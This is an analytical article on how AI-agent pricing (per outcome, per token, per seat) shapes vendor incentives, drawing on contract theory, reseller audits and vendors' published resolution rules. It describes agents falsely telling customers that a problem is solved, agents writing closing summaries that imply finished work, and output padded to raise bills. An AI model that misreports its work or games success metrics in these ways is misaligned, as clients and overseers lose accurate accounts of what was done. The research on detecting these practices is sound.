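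George Baker published a related model in 1992. As Holmstrom and Milgrom describe it, the payer's measure tracks the value of the work only imperfectly, and the hired party can see when the two diverge. The hired party then works on whatever raises the measure most, and the payer does best to weaken the incentive. For example, a $5 voucher might leave an annoyed shopper satisfied at the end of a chat, while correcting an error in the shopper's address would keep the next three parcels from going astray. If the metric covers only today's conversation, the vendor has a reason to build an agent that hands out vouchers.

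In these models, the hired party still does real work, even if it is the wrong work. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give an example closer to false reporting. In 1989, a South Carolina teacher gave students answers to questions on a statewide test to improve her performance rating.

### When faking the result is cheap

A separate line of theory deals with people who can change what the payer sees. In *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification*, Lacker and Weinberg (1989) consider two parties who share the risk of an uncertain income, where the one who receives the income can disguise its size at a cost. They look for the best contract that gives this party no reason to do so. For a broad range of falsification costs, that contract sets the same payment for all low incomes, and for higher incomes the payment rises by less than a dollar for each extra dollar of income.

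*Ex-post moral hazard and manipulation-proof contracts* (Lauzier, 2021) explains why a contract may need such a limit, using an entrepreneur who can secretly borrow money to inflate a firm's profit. Suppose the firm earns $50,000, and the entrepreneur receives $60,000 if profit reaches $100,000 and nothing otherwise. If secret loans carry 10% interest, the entrepreneur can borrow the missing $50,000, repay $55,000 and come out $5,000 ahead. A contract that paid $5,000 for an honest profit of $50,000 would leave the entrepreneur just as well off and save the interest. More generally, faking is profitable whenever it raises the reward by more than it costs.

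Under per-resolution pricing, the vendor earns $0.99 if a case is recorded as a success and nothing if it is recorded as a failure. A false sentence that might change the record, such as "your refund is on its way", costs well under a cent to generate. The vendor's only substantial cost is the expected loss from being caught, dL, which is the detection rate multiplied by the loss that follows detection. In the worked example, this comes to $0.40 at a 20% detection rate. Making a false report more expensive therefore requires raising either the detection rate or the loss.

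The alternative is to make payment depend less on the result, but this weakens the incentive to work. Lauzier describes a 2007 model by Crocker and Slemrod in which telling a small lie has little downside. In that model, the only contract that prevents all manipulation pays the same whatever the result, so the hired party has no reason to make an effort. The best contract allows some manipulation in return for more work.

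Lauzier finds that this trade is not always necessary. If the cost of faking rises in proportion to the size of the lie, the best contract prevents all manipulation. If the cost rises more steeply, tolerating some manipulation can be better, because a large reward makes the entrepreneur work harder and good work leaves fewer bad results to disguise. A client buying AI agents could therefore benefit from a contract that produces some false charges if it also produces enough extra real successes.

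### Outcome pay also rewards real effort

The model of false reporting starts from a failed task, but pay also affects how many tasks fail. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) describes a vendor that prefers a cheap language model while its client prefers a better, more expensive one. The client usually can't see which model is running. Under a flat fee, the vendor keeps whatever it saves by using the cheap one.

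Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, calculate how much of the value of the work a client must give up to overcome this problem. The vendor in their model chooses between a weak, cheap model and a strong, expensive one, then decides how many tokens to spend. The client cannot see either choice. It sees the quality of the answers, measured as accuracy, and pays the vendor a share α of their value. Accuracy rises with the number of tokens x, but each extra token adds less than the one before:

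accuracy = M(1 − e^(−kx))

M is the highest accuracy the model can reach, and k determines how quickly it gets there. If each token costs c, a vendor that uses x tokens earns α × accuracy − cx, with costs scaled so that one point of accuracy is worth one unit to the client. The vendor keeps adding tokens until the next one would cost more than the vendor's share of the improvement.

The vendor does no work if its share, α, is at or below c/(Mk), because even the first token isn't worth buying. Above that level, the vendor spends more tokens as its share rises. In many cases, there is also a higher threshold at which the vendor switches to the strong model, because its share of the gain from extra accuracy is large enough to cover that model's cost. Adding a flat fee changes neither decision, because the vendor receives the fee whatever it does.

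Sreenivas and Larson fitted this model to small open-weight language models answering maths problems. They also allowed for the tokens a model uses before it produces any correct answers. For one pair of Llama models, with ceilings of 50% and 82%, they set the stronger model's price per token at four times the weaker one's. The theory predicted that the vendor would switch models at a share of 36.7%. A learning algorithm that chose models and budgets by trial and error switched at 40.9%.

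The fitted curves imply that the client benefits greatly from offering a share large enough to make the vendor switch to the stronger model. At a 10% share, the vendor uses the weaker model and gets about 41% of the answers right. Accuracy rises to about 47% just below the share at which the vendor is predicted to switch, and to about 70% just above it. The client gives up over a third of the value at that point, but it keeps the equivalent of about 45 points of accuracy, compared with 37 under the best contract that leaves the vendor on the weaker model.

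Paying the vendor a larger share of the work's value does not always get the client a better model. When Sreenivas and Larson paired the weaker Llama with a small DeepSeek reasoning model, the share predicted to make the vendor choose the better model on the maths problems was 133% of the value of the work, which no client would pay. When they replaced the learning algorithm with larger language models, these chose the stronger Llama more often as the share rose, but used fewer tokens than would have been most profitable. Real vendors may likewise respond to incentives less precisely than the theory predicts.

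A vendor that pays for its own computing may also give up too early on difficult work. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max*, simulated employees who supervised a coding agent. They told some to keep the agent working and others to get a correct result at the lowest cost. On repairs to real software, the cost-conscious employees used less than half as many tokens and had almost the same overall success rate, 48.2% against 48.8%. On the hardest repairs, however, they succeeded 25.0% of the time, compared with 39.8% for the others. The researchers instructed the simulated employees to behave this way rather than paying them for results, so the study does not establish what an outcome contract would cause. But if such a contract did lead vendors to stop early, it would produce more failures that vendors have a reason to hide.

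### How false reports weaken the incentive to work

Sreenivas and Larson's result depends on the client being able to observe quality, which was possible in their experiments because every question had a known answer. If the client sees only the vendor's report, the vendor can claim perfect accuracy without using any tokens. A larger share then makes the claim more valuable to the vendor but gives it no more reason to do the work.

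The paper considers a client that pays a fixed cost to check every answer. In that case, the vendor's incentives stay the same, and the cost matters only if it makes the whole contract a bad deal. Sreenivas and Larson leave random checks to future work. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) studies contracts in which the client pays to inspect only some outcomes.

When checks catch only some false reports, an outcome vendor that disguises its failures has less to gain from real work than one that always reports honestly. In the worked example, the honest vendor receives $1.09 from a real success, counting future revenue, and an average of $0.15 from a failure, so turning a failure into a success gains it $0.94. For the vendor that disguises its failures, a failure already brings in an average of $0.47 at a 20% detection rate, so a real success adds only $0.62. In general,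 a real success adds d(p + R + L) for this vendor, which is $0.15 at a 5% detection rate.

Suppose this vendor could spend another $0.10 on computing to raise the agent's chance of success by 20 percentage points. The improvement is worth about $0.19 to an honest vendor, which should pay for it. If the vendor disguises its failures and the client catches 20% of them, the improvement is worth $0.12, which still justifies the expense. If the client catches only 5%, the improvement is worth $0.03, and the vendor makes more money by leaving the agent as it is.

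## What do per-token and per-seat billing reward?

Per-token and per-seat billing don't pay the vendor for reporting success, but both reward other ways of shortchanging the client. Per-token charges rise with the amount of work the software does, or appears to do, while a per-seat fee stays the same however little it does, so the vendor keeps whatever it saves.

### More words than the job needs

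A vendor paid by the token can raise the bill without reporting any false numbers, by making its model write more. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried five ways of doing this on four models that anyone can download. The simplest is to add a line asking for fuller explanations to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a vendor places ahead of each request. The client never sees this line. Other methods add text to the client's question to prompt more analysis, or retrain the model to be long-winded.

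Each method made the average answer more than ten times as long on every model, while accuracy fell by an average of 1.88 percentage points. At $40 per million output tokens, the list price of Claude Fable 5.2, a 500-token answer costs 2 cents and a 5,000-token answer costs 20 cents. A client that checked the token count would find nothing wrong, because the model did write all those tokens.

Long output isn't necessarily padding, since extra reasoning often improves an answer and a hard job may take an agent several attempts. Agents are also expensive by nature. *How are AI agents spending your tokens?* (Smith, 2026) reports research finding that agentic coding tasks use about 1,000 times as many tokens as chatting about code, and that most of the cost comes from the text the agent reads. A poorly organised agent that keeps rereading the same files can therefore run up a large bill while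 writing very little, and a vendor paid by the token has less reason to fix the problem.

Chen and colleagues also devised a test for padding that a client can run without inside access. The client sends each question twice, once unchanged and once with a request for a longer answer. An ordinary model writes much more the second time, but a model already instructed to be wordy writes only a little more. The test needs 20 questions, or 40 requests, and on the researchers' own models it raised false alarms less than 2% of the time on average.

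Chen and colleagues ran the test on 15 live services reselling OpenAI's models, and it flagged seven. They do not treat this as proof that any of the seven pads its answers. The flags may instead reflect differences between models, since the test flagged none of the four services offering GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model in the sample, but seven of the 11 offering newer ones. The researchers had set the threshold for a flag using small downloadable models, and some newer OpenAI models may simply respond less to a request for length. Running the same test on OpenAI's own service would help to show whether the flags come from padding or from the models themselves.

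### Tokens the model never wrote

The vendor also counts the tokens. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. If a model generates "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", the vendor could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and double the charge. The client receives the same word either way and cannot tell which tokens the model generated.

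One remedy is to make the vendor disclose how likely the model was to choose each token. Many services restrict a model to its more probable next tokens, so an odd split of a word would stand out as one the model could not have produced. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest split that still looks plausible is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly in every case. But a dishonest vendor doesn't need the longest split, and they describe a shortcut. It repeatedly splits whichever token in the output has the highest number in the model's vocabulary, which tends to be a long one, then checks whether the whole sequence is still plausible. If it isn't, the vendor reports the true count.

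The gain depends on how many unlikely tokens the service allows. On 600 real prompts to Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, the shortcut inflated the token count by up to 11.2% when the service let the model choose from tokens covering 99% of the probability. The maximum fell to 1.8% at 95% and 0.28% at 90%. The researchers used a setting that makes output unusually varied, the kind people choose for creative writing, so the 11.2% figure is a poor guide to a routine support call. They show that this kind of overcharging is possible and profitable, but don't claim that any company does it.

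Their solution is to charge by the character. If every character costs the same, splitting a word into different tokens cannot change the bill. They prove that this is the only scheme with that property among those that add up a price for each token and charge all characters equally. The vendor's profit would then vary from one answer to the next, because some text has more characters per token. Charging by the character would not stop padding, since a longer answer would still cost more. The scheme also depends on the client being able to see the text.

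Clients often can't see most of the tokens they pay for. Many models reason at length before answering, and the vendor may hide that reasoning but still charge for it. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) quotes the rule in OpenAI's documentation that invisible reasoning tokens "are billed as output tokens", and cites a similar rule at Google. *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that hidden tokens often outnumber visible ones by more than ten to one. It gives the example of one run of OpenAI's o3 model on a set of reasoning puzzles, which used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772.

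A vendor could inflate the hidden count by inventing a number, or it could mix cheap filler into the reasoning so that the number is true but the work is worthless. CoIn is a system that lets an outside auditor look for both:

1. The vendor turns each hidden token into a numerical fingerprint and combines all the fingerprints into one code, which it hands to the auditor.
2. The auditor picks some tokens at random. The vendor must produce fingerprints that fit the code, which it cannot do for tokens it left out when it made the code.
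3. Small trained classifiers check whether the sampled reasoning fits the text around it and has anything to do with the final answer. This is meant to catch filler.

In the best case, Sun and colleagues detected 94.7% of inflated counts. When the vendor had forged only 10% of the tokens, the detection rate fell to 40.1%, so a modest overcharge would usually go undetected in a single audit. A client could audit repeatedly, but only if the vendor cooperated, since the vendor has to produce the fingerprints.

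There is some evidence of unexplained charges, all of it involving resellers, which pass a client's requests on to a model developer, often at a discount. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 resellers with the official services for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 by sending them identical requests. Five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service. For one question, the official count was 36 tokens, while three resellers reported 4,416, 4,416 and 4,418.

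The researchers could check only one of these five resellers against its account balance, and there the client paid for the extra tokens. They could not establish why the tokens appeared. The reseller may have added a long hidden prompt to every request, in which case the model did read the text, or it may have changed the count. The effect on the client's bill is the same either way. At one reseller, the surplus of about 59,500 tokens was consistent with the coding software it had wrapped around the model. The almost identical totals at three others look more like the result of a shared supplier or piece of software than of three separate decisions to overcharge.

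### A cheaper model under a dearer name

If the price per token is fixed, a vendor can also increase its profit by using a model that costs less to run. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) gave an early account of this incentive, using the example of a healthcare provider that pays an AI service to summarise medical notes. Checking a summary properly means rereading the notes, so the provider may not notice that a weaker model wrote it.

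*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) explains that a vendor can substitute a quantized version of the same model, which stores the model's numbers with less precision to save memory and computing. A vendor may also switch models for an ordinary operational reason, such as moving requests to a less busy machine, but the client still doesn't get what it paid for.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested whether three unofficial resellers popular with researchers were substituting other models for the ones they sold. They bought access to eight models from each reseller and used a fingerprinting program, which identifies a model from its answers to a set of chosen questions. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers matched a different model from the one on sale. At two resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small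 free model. In a trial where the researchers knew the right answer, the program wrongly flagged 3% of honest services, so error is unlikely to explain the 11 mismatches.

A matching fingerprint did not guarantee good service either. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the real model's fingerprint, but they answered about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues could not determine the cause.

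The models in that study are now old, but Wu and colleagues found similar gaps with current ones. They asked questions that the official models usually got right and cheaper models tended to miss. At one discount reseller, the model sold as Claude Opus 5 answered 41% correctly, compared with 100% for the official version. A substitute model could explain this, but so could altered instructions or a stricter policy on refusals. In a pilot, removing an instruction about refusing raised one Opus score from 6 to 20 out of 40.

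Token billing can pay for a great deal of activity and still discourage the work that would make an agent succeed. According to Sreenivas and Larson's summary, Bu and Ma (2026) argue in *AI-agent pricing should become more outcome-dependent* that token prices give too little reward for effort the client cannot see. A vendor might improve a coding agent by choosing a better model or by teaching it to find the right file at once. The better model would cost the vendor more to run, and the quicker search would leave it fewer tokens to bill.

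### Overstating work and overstating success

All of these methods overstate the quantity or quality of the work done, and token billing pays for that directly. It rewards overstated success only if the client comes back, and a false report of completion can lose the vendor the revenue from another attempt. The vendor may gain more from an agent that delays reporting that it has finished and keeps running more tests. During a trial, however, a software company may judge a coding agent by how many bugs it reports as fixed. The vendor then has the same incentive to inflate that number whether it will later charge by the token or by the fix.

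Fees per action and per conversation also reward activity. Salesforce's two-action order enquiry would cost the client $0.60 instead of $0.20 if the agent went through both steps three times before finding the order. The client has little protection, because the vendor decides what counts as an action and can split one step into two, much as it could split a token.

A vendor that charges per conversation gains nothing from extra steps within one chat but earns more when people have to come back. Suppose an agent falsely tells a shopper that a refund is on its way. At $2 per conversation, the client pays once for the false assurance and again a week later when the shopper asks where the money is. The earlier model of false reporting assumes that only an honest failure leads to more paid work. Here a false success does too, which removes one of the vendor's reasons to be honest. A client can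 check for this by counting how many people return with the same problem.

### Why a flat fee rewards stopping early

Under a seat licence, extra work costs the vendor money but brings in no more revenue. Salesforce, for example, charges $125 a month for unmetered use by one employee. If each attempt at a task costs the vendor 20 cents in computing, that fee covers 625 attempts. The vendor therefore saves money when the employee accepts the first attempt instead of asking for another.

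If the first attempt fails but the agent reports success, the vendor avoids the cost of a retry unless somebody notices. This can happen without the vendor telling the agent to lie. The vendor might, for legitimate reasons, limit the number of steps, lower the default amount of reasoning or train the model to be brief. An agent that runs out of steps may then write a closing summary that implies it finished.

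*Teaming Up with AI* also says that token billing can encourage wordiness, while subscriptions can encourage a vendor to settle for lower quality. In the simulation by Xu and colleagues, economising did the most harm on the hardest repairs, so a client with a flat-rate agent should expect any loss of quality to show up on difficult work.

Vendors mostly control the cost of heavy users by openly setting limits. BCG's *Rethinking B2B Software Pricing in the Era of AI* predicts that software companies will cap usage, raise prices or reserve their agents for more expensive plans when their margins are under pressure. When Anthropic announced weekly limits for its Claude subscriptions in July 2025, it said they would affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. It also said that some people were running its coding agent, Claude Code, around the clock or sharing accounts. One subscriber on a $200 plan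 had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

Limits make the vendor's costs predictable, but they can leave the client with half-finished work. *Teaming Up with AI* reports users' complaints that incomplete responses use up much of their allowance. A limit also brings back some of the incentives of token billing. If users who reach the limit buy a bigger plan or pay for extra usage, a vendor can gain from an agent that uses up the allowance quickly.

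Complaints about falling quality are harder to interpret. Users of Claude Code reported that it had become worse at complex engineering tasks. Its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the decline to design changes that let the model adjust how long it thought and set the default effort level to the middle of the range. *Teaming Up with AI* describes these changes as meant to save tokens and speed up replies, and treats the result as preliminary evidence that agents behave as if they were maximising profit.

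That inference is weak. The changes probably did save Anthropic money on subscribers, but people also like quick replies, and a subscriber with a weekly limit can fit in more tasks if each uses less of it. Stronger evidence would be a vendor reducing its agent's effort for subscribers but not for clients who pay by the token, since the vendor keeps the saving only with subscribers.

Quality can also fall by accident. After complaints in August and September 2025, Anthropic published *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which traced the drop in quality to three overlapping bugs. The company said it never lowers model quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders cannot fully check this, but such bugs would have produced the same complaints under any pricing model.

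### Renewals and the hours on a dashboard

A vendor that charges per seat has to persuade the client to renew, often by showing that the software saves time. Because the vendor runs the software, it can supply the evidence of those savings itself.

Microsoft's dashboard for Copilot, the assistant built into its office programs, includes a figure called "Copilot assisted hours". The dashboard counts actions such as summarising a meeting or drafting an email, and multiplies them by amounts of time taken from Microsoft's research on Copilot users. It can then convert the hours into money at an hourly rate the client can change. Microsoft publishes the method and calls the result an estimate. But the estimate is based on use, so an email draft that an employee deletes can add as much to the total as one the employee sends, and time spent correcting a bad summary doesn't reduce it.

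Asking employees how much time they save has a different weakness. They may find it hard to judge how long a task would have taken without the software, and those who enjoy using it may overestimate the savings. In late 2024, the UK's Government Digital Service gave Copilot to 20,000 civil servants for three months. Its *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reported an average saving of 26 minutes a day, based on users' own estimates.

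The Department for Business and Trade ran its own trial over the same period, with 1,000 licences. Its evaluation, published in 2025, found that 72% of users were satisfied. The department also observed people doing set tasks. Those with Copilot summarised reports faster and better than those without it. They made slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse. They also analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately. The department found no evidence that time savings had made staff more productive, but it had collected limited data on this.

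The two trials can both be right, because a person can save time on an email without the department producing more. But a renewal decision can depend heavily on which measure the customer uses. Copilot cost $30 per user per month when it went on sale to large businesses. If an hour of an employee's time is worth $30, the licence pays for itself by saving one hour a month, so it would still be worth buying if the civil servants' estimate of nine hours were several times too high. The observed tasks suggest that some jobs, such as spreadsheet analysis, might take longer with Copilot.

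An inflated estimate of hours saved overstates success even if every action on the dashboard took place. A single report containing that estimate may determine whether the client pays for thousands of licences, whereas a false success under outcome pricing earns the vendor a dollar or two. A vendor that charges per seat may therefore gain little from any one false "done" but a great deal from inflating its annual estimate of hours saved.

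### Competition, reputation and testing

A vendor that inflates its bills or lowers quality risks losing the client to a rival, and some evidence suggests that most vendors keep to their published terms. Wu and colleagues could compare charges with account balances at six of the 20 resellers, and at all six the charge matched the listed price for the reported tokens to the cent. In the first round, 11 of the 20 showed no detectable drop in answer quality.

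Testing is also becoming cheaper. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a way to check for misreported token counts, and *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a low-cost test that also estimates what share of requests a reseller sends to a substitute model. A simpler check is for a client to send the same request to a reseller and the official service and compare the token counts.

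A determined vendor can still evade many tests. Cai and colleagues trained programs to distinguish a model's answers from those of its quantized version, but the programs were right only about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. A vendor can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Even when a vendor doesn't do this, the questions may fail to reveal a substitute. Zhang and colleagues found one reseller whose GPT-4o-mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small free model. The two models scored within two percentage points of each other on hard science questions, though on competition maths the real GPT-4o-mini scored 14% and the other 3%.

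When Wu and colleagues repeated their tests 11 to 18 days later, the verdict changed for seven of the 35 combinations of reseller and model. One reseller that charged the official price passed the first round, but in the second, its version of GPT-6 Astra performed much worse than the official one, and some of its answers placed past events in the future. A client that tested the vendor only before signing would have missed this change.

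Price competition can make this worse. Artola Velasco and colleagues imagine a dishonest vendor that charges 20% less per token than an honest one but reports 25% more tokens. It earns the same from each answer and attracts more clients, because they compare advertised prices. Wu and colleagues' results are consistent with this but don't confirm it. They found quality gaps at seven of ten discount resellers and two of ten others, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and they hadn't chosen the resellers at random. A client can protect itself by giving two vendors the same jobs from its own work and comparing the total cost per job done properly.

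Reputation matters most to well-known companies. Of the 17 unofficial resellers that Zhang and colleagues identified, 15 were run by individuals who did not clearly identify themselves, and four had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have much more reputation to lose. But the reseller studies cannot show whether those companies count correctly, because the researchers used the official services as their benchmark.

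Clients of agent vendors may not even have an official number of tokens or attempts to compare with the bill, because two vendors' agents will plan the same job differently. A vendor's reputation then depends on what clients can see for themselves. Claude Code's users were professional programmers who worked with it every day, and their complaints drew a public explanation from the person who built it. A company that receives a tidy report on 240 files is less likely to complain, because it may not learn that the agent opened only one of them until something goes wrong.

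## What do outcome contracts count as a success?

*From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (Gupta, 2026) examined 75 AI products, 52 of which had public pricing. The only vendors with outcome prices were Fin, Zendesk, Salesforce and Sierra, which all sell customer-service agents. Like Bain, Gupta thinks this is because both sides can observe a resolution. The vendors' billing rules suggest this is only partly true. A vendor can observe that an end user has stopped writing, but it has to infer whether the agent solved the problem or they gave up.

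### How Fin decides what to bill

Intercom now goes by the name of its support agent, Fin. Salesforce completed its $3.6 billion purchase of the company in September 2026, according to Dina (2026), in *Salesforce closes Fin and weighs a $2bn Listen Labs deal*. Fin charges $0.99 per outcome, and its rules for a resolution work like this:

1. The agent must give an actual answer. A reply to a greeting doesn't count, and neither does a clarifying question that the end user ignores.
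2. If the end user then writes something like "That helped", Fin records a confirmed resolution.
3. If the end user leaves without asking for more help, Fin records an assumed resolution. It treats 24 hours of silence after the last answer as leaving.
4. If the end user later returns to the same conversation for more help, Fin removes the charge, even if the billing period has ended.
5. Fin charges at most once per conversation, however many questions it answers.

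According to its help pages, Fin charges when a frustrated customer gets an answer and then leaves. It doesn't charge if the agent detects the frustration and hands the customer over to the client's staff, and it advises clients to set up rules that make this handover more likely.

Suppose a shopper asks Fin about a missing refund, learns that refunds take five to seven working days, and closes the chat. A day later, the store owes $0.99. If the refund never comes and the shopper reopens the same chat, Fin reverses the charge. But the reversal rule covers only that conversation, so the charge stands if the shopper phones the store instead. If the shopper starts a new chat, the store could pay a second time for the same missing refund.

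Fin also charges for some conversations that it hands to a person. A client can write a Procedure, a set of instructions for one kind of request, that ends with a handoff to staff. An insurer might use one to collect the details of a claim before an adjuster takes over. Fin charges $0.99 for each of these handoffs but leaves them out of its resolution rate. It charges nothing if the Procedure breaks down, or if the handoff results from a general escalation rule that the client has set for all conversations.

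The rules published under the Intercom name cover more situations. On the phone, where an outcome costs $1.99, a call that ends after one answer counts as a resolution, even if the line drops. If an end user asks for a person but the client has set the agent to collect information first, and the end user goes silent at that point, the company still bills for a resolution. On the same page, the company promises never to charge when someone explicitly asks for a human, so a client would need to find out which rule applies.

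For sales enquiries, the company charges $9.99 when Fin decides that a prospect meets the client's criteria and $0.99 when it decides that they don't. The company therefore earns $9 more from a doubtful prospect if Fin approves them. A wrong approval would be easier to catch than a false resolution, because the client's salespeople soon speak to the prospect.

### How Zendesk's success rate rose without changing the bill

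Zendesk waits 72 hours after the end user's last message, then uses a language model to judge from the conversation whether the agent resolved the request satisfactorily. If the model rates the request as resolved, Zendesk records a verified resolution and charges for it. Otherwise, it records a contained resolution, which is free. The Pricing Conundrum's *Outcome-based Pricing in Practice* puts the price at about $1.50 per resolution for clients that commit to a volume and about $2 for those that don't.

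Zendesk's published test used to be looser. Under its 2024 pricing rules, Zendesk required its model to confirm that the agent's reply was relevant. "Refunds take five to seven working days" is a relevant reply to a shopper with a missing refund, even if nobody has issued the refund. Some automatic email replies also counted if 72 hours passed without a response, but Zendesk stopped charging for those in May 2026.

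In the same month, Zendesk (2026) changed the success rate on its dashboard. The old rate was verified resolutions divided by all conversations. The new one also counts contained resolutions in the numerator. Zendesk told clients that the rate might rise and said it would still bill only for verified resolutions.

Imagine a retailer whose agent has 1,000 conversations in a month:

| How Zendesk classifies the conversation | Number | In the old rate? | In the new rate? | Billed? |
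|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified resolution | 500 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contained resolution | 150 | No | Yes | No |
| Escalated to a person after some help from the agent | 250 | No | No | No |
| Small talk or system replies only | 100 | No | No | No |

The success rate rises from 50% to 65%, while the invoice stays at $750 (at $1.50 per resolution). The retailer also appears to pay less per success, about $1.15 ($750 divided by 650 successes).

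Zendesk said it wanted to show clients more fully how much work their agents handle. The dashboard lists verified and contained resolutions separately, so clients can still calculate the old rate. But Zendesk also applied the new categories to as much as two years of past conversations. The chart may therefore show no jump in May, and its rate for last year may be higher than the one in last year's report.

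The contained group includes conversations that did not pass a check by Zendesk's own model. Some of those end users may have got what they needed, because the check can reject a good answer. Even so, Zendesk had earlier said the check delivered "a true automation rate", and the new rate counts conversations that failed it. The change adds no fees, but a higher rate could help Zendesk when clients decide whether to renew.

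### HubSpot, Salesforce and Sierra

HubSpot charges $0.50 per resolved conversation, according to *The Pricing Conundrum*. HubSpot's *Understand the customer agent* (2026) defines a resolution as a conversation in which the agent cites a source or performs an action, and the end user doesn't trigger a handoff to a person within 72 hours of their last message. Only the end user can trigger this handoff, by asking for a person or using a phrase the client has chosen. If an employee notices a bad answer and steps in unasked, the conversation can still count as resolved.

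After the 72 hours, HubSpot doesn't change the status, even if the end user complains or asks for a transfer. If the end user then replies to an email thread, the conversation reopens and HubSpot can charge a second time. HubSpot describes this as billing for separate issues, but the rule as written would also allow a second charge for another attempt at the same issue.

Salesforce waits the shortest time before billing for a conversation in which the end user has gone silent. It charges $2 after two hours on messaging channels or 10 minutes on the phone. Salesforce told Martin that a resolution needs at least two turns of messages and no explicitly negative final feedback. The conversation must also end either without an escalation or with explicitly positive feedback.

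When it launched this pricing, Salesforce said there would be no charge if a customer "asks for a human or walks away unhappy". Under the formal definition, unhappy customers have to say they are unhappy for the charge not to apply. If a client disputes a charge, Salesforce offers transcripts to show that it applied the rules correctly. These would show whether the customer asked for a person, but not whether the agent's answer worked. Some clients can avoid the issue because Salesforce also sells unlimited resolutions for a price per login or per member, according to *Salesforce’s new prepackaged service agent gets progressive disclosure right*.

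Sierra publishes no general definition of a resolution, because it agrees on the criteria with each client. It says only that it doesn't charge for unresolved or escalated conversations "in most cases". Sierra also charges for outcomes such as persuading a subscriber not to cancel. These are harder to attribute to the agent, because some subscribers who ask to cancel would have changed their minds anyway.

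| Vendor | Price per resolution | Silence needed | Further test | If the end user comes back after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fin | $0.99 | 24 hours | None stated | Removes the charge if it is the same conversation |
| Zendesk | About $1.50 to $2 | 72 hours | Language model reads the conversation | No reversal stated |
| HubSpot | $0.50 | 72 hours | Agent must cite a source or perform an action | Charge stands, and a second is possible by email |
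| Salesforce | $2 | 2 hours, or 10 minutes by phone | Two turns and no negative feedback | No reversal stated |
| Sierra | Negotiated | Negotiated | Negotiated | Negotiated |

A longer wait gives the end user more time to complain, but it doesn't help with people who never complain. Fin's short wait and generous reversal could suit a client whose customers tend to reopen old chats. Zendesk's model may offer more protection to a client whose customers usually phone after a bad chat, because it can reject a conversation without the end user doing anything.

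### What happens to the silent end users?

In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a post on Intercom's forum, a client (bosbeest, 2025) reported that Fin had taken part in 40 conversations over four weeks and had marked 16 as resolved. The client read the conversations and judged that Fin had not solved nine of those 16. That leaves seven resolutions out of 40, or 17.5%, compared with 40% on the dashboard. The post gives 12.5%, which looks like an arithmetic mistake.

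This is an anecdote from a dissatisfied client that graded the conversations itself. Even if the 16 conversations were a random sample of Fin's resolutions at that company, the true share of unsolved cases could be between about a third and three-quarters.

The exchange that followed better shows how confusing the rules can be. The client believed it no longer had to pay for these cases, because Intercom had said at an event six days earlier that it wouldn't bill for a conversation if the client's staff replied after Fin. Company representatives corrected this on the forum, explaining that a reply from staff makes no difference and that Intercom bills whenever the end user gets an answer and doesn't ask for more help. bosbeest objected that the earlier rule had appeared on a huge slide next to the company's chief product officer, and Intercom admitted it had made a mistake.

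A larger independent audit would ask end users who stopped replying, at several vendors' clients, whether they still had the problem, but the closest substitutes come from vendors. In *The AI resolution rate gap*, Jovanović (2026) counted 29,003 conversations handled by the agent of Outlearn, which competes with Fin and Zendesk. The agent closed 45.9% of them without human help and passed 5.7% to a person. In the other 48.4%, the end user left or stopped after an answer. If Outlearn counted these as resolved too, its success rate would be 94.3%.

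At $0.99 each, the bill for the same work would be about $13,200 under the stricter count and $27,100 under the looser one. The looser figure is an upper limit, because Fin, for example, wouldn't bill for people who left before getting an answer. Jovanović also didn't check whether the agent had solved the problem in the conversations it closed, so 45.9% doesn't measure true resolutions either. The count does show that, at one vendor, conversations most often ended in silence. Of the 12 other vendors she reviewed, ten advertised a resolution rate, but only three defined one, and none disclosed how many conversations the rate covered.

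In research by the vendor Ada and the survey firm NewtonX (2026), 24% of 2,000 consumers said AI alone had resolved their issue, far below the 76% average that Dina reports is claimed for Fin. The figures cover different companies, and people may remember bad service better than good, so the gap doesn't measure the share of false resolutions. Ada also had a commercial reason to publicise the gap, since it sells a competing agent.

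### Vendors that grade their own work

How much Zendesk gets paid depends partly on its own model's judgments. Atlassian, another software company, also uses its own language model to judge resolutions. Its *About customer service agent resolutions* tells clients that the definition of a resolution will help them plan for future billing changes.

Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate*, a guide for buyers, says that most vendors use their own AI to grade their own agents, which creates "an inherent conflict of interest", especially when billing depends on the grade. It adds that the grades may still be right. The guide recommends asking vendors whether the same AI both answers and grades, whether the client can overrule a grade, and how many end users reopen a "resolved" conversation within 24 or 48 hours.

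Fin's assumed resolutions don't distinguish a satisfied customer from one who gave up, which is the same flaw the guide criticises in vendors that count every conversation that never reaches human staff. Fin does require its agent to have given an answer first, and it removes the charge if the customer returns. Fin also promotes its CX Score, a quality rating for every conversation, as going beyond the agent's own assessment, but Fin's AI produces that score too, so it isn't independent of the vendor.

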